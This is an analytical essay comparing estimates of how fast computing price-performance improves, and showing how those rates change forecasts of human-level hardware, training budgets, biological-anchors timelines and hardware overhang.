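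Some estimates appear to disagree only because one measures falling prices and the other measures rising performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their results with those of Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of computing speed fell by about 24% a year. That is equivalent to a 32% annual rise in performance per dollar, almost the same as the 31.3% Del Sozzo and colleagues found for single precision. The comparison isn't quite settled, because Baily and colleagues also report that speeds rose by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%, which implies that performance per dollar grew by only 24%.

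### Running the 2020 rates forward

Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, gives about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016, a 10x time of 5.7 years. Over the same nine years, AI Impacts' headline 10x times imply gains of about 3 times for single precision (17 years), 8 times for half precision (10 years) and 63 times for half-precision fused multiply-adds (5 years). The fused multiply-add rate therefore came closest on this test.

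The match is loose, however, because AI Impacts tracked the cheapest GPUs and both of these are expensive datacenter chips. The 37-fold gain also seems to depend on 4-bit arithmetic, at which the GB300 is unusually fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the GPU in GB300 systems, at 14,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers and 4,500 trillion with 8-bit numbers. At the 8-bit speed, the gain per dollar would be about 24-fold.

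A bigger problem is that the test starts too early. AI Impacts' half-precision data already covered 2015 to 2020, including the arrival of tensor cores, so the first four years don't test a prediction. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is a fairer starting point. In Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 gives about 3.6 times the A100's performance per dollar, or roughly four times after adjusting for inflation. Over five years, AI Impacts' three rates predict gains of 2, 3 and 10 times. The half-precision rate (3 times) now comes closest, and the fused multiply-add rate (10 times) is far too fast. The 37-fold gain includes a roughly tenfold gain that came before the A100.

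For single precision, a gaming card allows a closer comparison. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay from 2023, lists AMD's RX 7600 at $270 and about 21.5 trillion FLOPS, or $0.013 per gigaFLOPS. The lowest release price AI Impacts had found was $0.03, in 2017. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter in between, so the real price fell roughly threefold in six years. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about 13 years, although the rounding of $0.03 alone could shift this by two years either way. One card is weak evidence, but it suggests that the slow single-precision trend in release prices was real and continued after AI Impacts stopped measuring.

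### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The essay argues that studies like these look at too short a period. It extends the inventor Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing speed per dollar, which begins in 1900 and curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time therefore keeps shrinking, and the author estimated that it had reached 0.93 years by 2023. The essay attributes this to a repeated pattern in which each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, until another replaces it. A study of GPUs alone would capture the last slow stage and miss whatever comes next. If the long curve continued, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on an ordinary exponential trend.

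This argument has some merit. Farmer and colleagues also found faster-than-exponential improvement over long periods, and series limited to one kind of hardware do miss the jumps between kinds. But the forecast relies on a weak fit. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* matched an equation to Kurzweil's curve by eye, and its table of recent chips mixes 8-bit and 16-bit speeds.

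A former chip designer replied to the essay with figures from Wikipedia's price list. A hundredfold improvement took 6 years from 1997, 9 years from 2003 and 11 years from 2012. That is a tenfold improvement every 3, 4.5 and 5.5 years respectively, so progress was slowing when, under the theory, it should have been speeding up. The list has faults, including mixed number formats, but it spans several changes of hardware.

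Growth since 2023 has also been slower than a doubling time of 0.93 years or less implies. At that rate, price-performance should have risen almost eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's spending-weighted measure rose only 2.5-fold. That measure lags behind the best chips because it averages over everything buyers chose, but even the GB300 at the end of 2025 had only about three times the price-performance of the H100 in early 2023. A new kind of hardware could still bring a large jump, but the curve is no reason to expect one by 2030 in particular.

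## How the price trend enters forecasts of AI timelines and hardware overhang

Forecasters often use the price trend to predict when the hardware for an AI mind will become cheap. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* identifies a change in the trend as one of the main ways such predictions could go wrong. The basic method is to estimate how much computation the AI needs, price it today, and work out when the price will fall to what someone would pay:

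waiting time = 10x time × log₁₀(cost today ÷ budget)

If the hardware costs a thousand times the budget, its price must fall by that factor before the budget covers it. This takes 12 years if the price falls tenfold every 4 years, 36 years if it falls tenfold every 12 years, and 51 years if it falls tenfold every 17 years.

Forecasts also depend on the starting price. In 2015 AI Impacts could not tell whether a gigaFLOPS cost $3 or $0.08. The price would take about 6 years to fall from $3 to $0.08 if it dropped tenfold every 4 years, and about 27 years if it dropped tenfold every 17 years.

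### Hardware that matches the brain

Early forecasts usually compared hardware with the human brain. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) priced hardware matching several published estimates of the brain's speed and calculated when each would cost $100 an hour, roughly the cost of a well-paid person. She assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years. The last two columns of the table apply the same formula to the slower rates.

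| Brain's speed (FLOPS) | Price per hour in 2015 | $100 an hour at a 10x time of 4 years | At 12 years | At 17 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ (Moravec) | $3 | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | 2019 | 2027 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁸ (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $100,000 | 2027 | 2051 | 2066 |
| 10²² (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $1 billion | 2043 | 2099 | 2134 |
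| 10²⁵ (Sandberg and Bostrom) | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2135 | 2185 |

The requirement is much more uncertain than the trend. The estimates in the table span 11.5 orders of magnitude, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸. AI Impacts says it did not investigate the figures in detail and that some don't look credible. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds 4 years to the wait at the fast rate and 17 at the slow one, so uncertainty about the requirement matters more if the trend slows.

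The highest estimates of the brain's computing power are probably the wrong ones to use. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 essay, points out that they measure the computing power needed to simulate a physical brain, and much of the brain's physical detail may be irrelevant to thinking. The essay favors Moravec's and Kurzweil's lower figures, which come from comparing parts of the brain with programs that do similar jobs. Eric Drexler used comparisons of this kind to estimate the brain's basic capacity at below 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

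If the low estimates of the brain's computing power are right, hardware to match it became affordable some time ago. Grace estimated that hardware matching Moravec's figure fell to $100 an hour in about 2009. She noted that passing this threshold uneventfully would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important. Human-level AI did not appear in 2009, so either Moravec's figure is too low or hardware at that price isn't enough.

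AI Impacts also estimated the brain's capacity in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer passes information around a large network. This avoids having to count the brain's operations. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which neurons fire, which gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Its *Costs of human-level hardware* puts the price of a machine with that capacity at $200 million to $7 billion. The same page's estimate based on FLOPS ranges from $100,000 to $30 quadrillion.

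The communication estimate has a far narrower range, but it depends on a separate price trend. AI Impacts assumed, though it was fairly unsure of the rate, that TEPS per dollar also grows tenfold every four years, and estimated that the price would reach $100 an hour in 7 to 13 years. Memory bandwidth per dollar on Nvidia's datacenter chips has since grown much more slowly, at a rate of tenfold every 31 to 51 years. If TEPS per dollar grew that slowly, even the 7-year wait would become more than 50 years. TEPS also depends on the links between chips, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

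AI Impacts' fullest calculation is in *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), which counts hardware as human-level when it matches the brain at the cost of a person paid $100 an hour. Over three years that comes to $2.6 million, so the hardware must deliver between 0.4 × 10¹⁰ and 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar. AI Impacts put cheap hardware in 2017 at 0.03 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS per dollar. If that figure grows 16% a year, human-level hardware arrives between 14 years before 2017 and 41 years after it. AI Impacts also ran the calculation with full probability distributions and estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

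The 41-year estimate depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. AI Impacts listed rates from 16% to 78% a year but used only the lowest in that calculation. At 78%, the largest gap would close in 11 years.

Prices have since fallen most of the way to these levels. AMD's RX 7600, the 2023 gaming card listed earlier at $0.013 per gigaFLOPS, offers 7.7 × 10¹⁰ single-precision FLOPS per dollar, within a factor of two of the most demanding figure. This calculation uses the card's peak speed and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, but on this definition human-level hardware has arrived or nearly so, even on the slow trend.

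### Carey's limit on spending

Running an AI is only part of the cost. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* gives the basic objection to brain-based forecasts: someone must also create the software, and in machine learning that means paying for the hardware to train it. Later forecasts therefore estimate when a developer could afford the training.

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computation in the largest AI experiments had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for that:

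1. Computation per experiment was growing about tenfold a year.
2. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey took both ends of this range from AI Impacts.
3. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
4. The largest so far, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million.
5. A large technology company might spend up to $20 billion on one experiment and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, and would reach it in 5 to 6 years.
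6. Special hardware that made computation 1,000 times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years.

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. The third step of the calculation has an error, because a footnote inverts the growth rate of computation. Cost should rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. This correction brings the government's limit forward to between 4.5 and 5.5 years, but barely changes the conclusion.

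The choice between the two price trends changed the government's limit by only about a year. Computation was growing by an order of magnitude a year, and falling prices accounted for at most a quarter of that, so the rest had to come from increased spending.

The trend broke long before these limits. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train in 2017. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* On the old trend, the largest experiment of 2020 would have used roughly a thousand times more. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) cites later data that put the doubling time nearer six months. The early break doesn't contradict the argument, because Carey had called the figures upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner.

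The price trend matters more when training computation grows more slowly. The retrospective puts recent growth at 3.6-fold a year. If computation keeps growing at that rate, training costs starting again from $10 million would reach $200 billion in about 9 years with computing prices falling tenfold every 12 years, and in about 14 years with prices falling tenfold every 4 years.

Carey also estimated how much computation an AI would need if it learned as efficiently as a child. Simulating a brain at 10¹⁸ FLOPS for 18 years takes about 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. On the old trend, experiments would have reached that size by about 2022. If their size instead grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3, they would reach it around 2027.

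### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, became the best-known forecast of this type. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Three factors determine what a developer can afford:

effective computation = operations per dollar × dollars spent × gain from better algorithms

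Cotra compared this with a probability distribution for the computation required. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said the distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow tenfold every 8.3 years, and level off after improving by six orders of magnitude by 2100. According to Hadshar's summary, Cotra thought recent progress, which had been slower than the old trend, was the better guide because it probably reflected diminishing returns. But she thought it wrong to extend the slower rate over many decades, because the old trend had lasted a long time and survived several changes of hardware. She also expected a one-off gain from chips specialised for deep learning, and further gains from technologies such as optical computing.

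According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra's appendix breaks down how hardware might improve over about 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Three further factors of 2 would come from lower costs, partly because makers could spread research spending over more years once progress slowed. Together these make a 144-fold improvement, or a doubling every 2.8 years, which is a little slower than she assumed. Only the factor of 3 is Moore's law in the traditional sense. Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable".

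In 2022 she revised the starting point. The A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and software reached about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections change the starting point by a factor of 6 to 13.5. At the rate of improvement she assumed, hardware takes 6 to 9 years to improve that much.

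In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, forecast prices that imply a halving time of 4.1 years, or a 10x time of about 14 years. When the organisers put the superforecasters' numbers for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

Prices were not the main cause of the difference between the two forecasts. Between 2025 and 2050, operations per dollar grow about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and 70-fold at the superforecasters' rate, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude. Spending grows 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and 8-fold at the superforecasters' rate, a difference of 2.1 orders of magnitude. Both differences are small compared with the range of the computing requirement, which spans 22 orders of magnitude.

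The price forecasts differed partly because they measured different things. The tournament question covered the retail price of a gigaFLOPS on a widely used processor, which excludes gains specific to machine learning, such as those from shorter number formats. Cotra included those gains. AI Impacts' single-precision trend differs from the faster trends in the same way. Hadshar found that both forecasts of operations per dollar were already wrong by 2023, though Cotra's was closer.

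The writer Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since computation would then eventually become cheap enough for almost any requirement. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so this assumption mattered little. Its retrospective finds that Cotra was close on prices and spending but far off on algorithms, which became about 3 times more efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she expected. Her rate for prices, a tenfold fall every 8.3 years, has held up well and is near the slow end of the range that contains most of the rates measured by 2026.

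### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Some newer models keep the same structure. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes hardware price-performance as one of four inputs, alongside investment, algorithmic progress and the computation required. Tom Davidson's takeoff-speeds model extends Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up its own development. *Takeoff speeds update* reruns Davidson's model using Epoch AI's data, with effective computation growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. A similar rerun, described by Astral Codex Ten, uses 10.7-fold growth and predicts human-level general AI in 2030.

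When effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, the price trend hardly affects the date. If a forecast requires five more orders of magnitude of effective computation, reaching that level takes 4.9 years. That growth includes a price-performance improvement of perhaps 41% a year, the half-precision rate measured on Nvidia's datacenter chips. If price-performance instead took 17 years to improve tenfold, the wait would be 5.3 years, and if it took 4 years, the wait would be 4.4 years. The choice between these two trends changes the date by 11 months, compared with 39 years in the earlier thousandfold example.

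*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that a takeoff to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029 if progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace. Allowing for slower growth in training computation and in the number of human researchers moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Together, these two slowdowns add a delay of a year or less, and a change in chip prices alone would presumably cause a smaller one.

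Other evidence has moved AI Futures Project's dates further. In early 2026, the project reported that one author's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. With dates this close, the difference between AI Impacts' fastest and slowest rates of price decline matters little.

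The price trend matters far more if AI takes longer, for example until the 2050s, because spending can't keep growing so fast. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. Once spending reaches the cap, getting ten times as much computation takes about 4 years if the price falls tenfold every 4 years, and about 14 years if it falls tenfold every 17 years.

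### Hardware overhang

Cheap hardware can also create a hardware overhang, in which computation has been sufficient for years and developers lack only the right algorithm. Once they find it, they can immediately scale up the new software by running many copies or running it faster. *On AI and Compute* predicted that training computation would pass human milestones before anyone had suitable algorithms, creating some overhang. It warned that software breakthroughs are harder to foresee and monitor than new hardware, and that falling prices would slowly allow more people to use those breakthroughs.

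The surplus depends on how long the hardware waits for the software:

surplus = 10^(delay ÷ 10x time)

Suppose the software for AI arrives ten years after a fixed budget could first buy enough hardware to run it. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 years, the same budget will by then buy about 316 times the computation needed. If a tenfold fall takes 12 years, it will buy about 7 times the computation needed, and if it takes 17 years, about 4 times.

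If prices fall slowly enough, the hardware may still be unaffordable when the software arrives, so there is no overhang. Suppose the hardware cost a thousand times the budget in 2015 and the software arrives in 2037. If the price falls tenfold every 4 years, the hardware becomes affordable in 2027, and by 2037 the budget buys 316 times the amount needed. If the same drop takes 12 years, the hardware still costs about 15 times the budget in 2037, and the developers have to wait. Slower price declines therefore push back dates that depend on hardware and make a sudden jump from overhang less likely.

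Falling prices are only one source of overhang, and the others could be larger. A developer who finds a promising method can also spend more on it. By Carey's figures, a company could have spent 2,000 times what AlphaGo Zero cost. Computing prices would take 13 years to fall by that factor if they fell tenfold every 4 years, and 56 years if they fell tenfold every 17 years. The room to increase spending shrinks as labs spend more. A lab that already spends $2 billion out of a possible $20 billion can scale up only tenfold.

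Chips bought for training provide another surplus. Suppose training an AI takes as much computing as running a brain for 18 years, as in Carey's childhood example, and the developer finishes in three months. When training ends, the same chips can run 72 copies at human speed. Carey's more demanding example assumes 300 years of experience, roughly the time a person would need to play AlphaGo Zero's games, and would leave enough chips for 1,200 copies. Slower price declines don't shrink this surplus, and a harder training problem makes it larger.

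Better algorithms add to the surplus by reducing the computation each copy needs. If the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency also applied to running the AI, existing chips could run nine times as many copies after two years. Falling prices alone would take about 16 years to produce an equal gain if they fell tenfold every 17 years.
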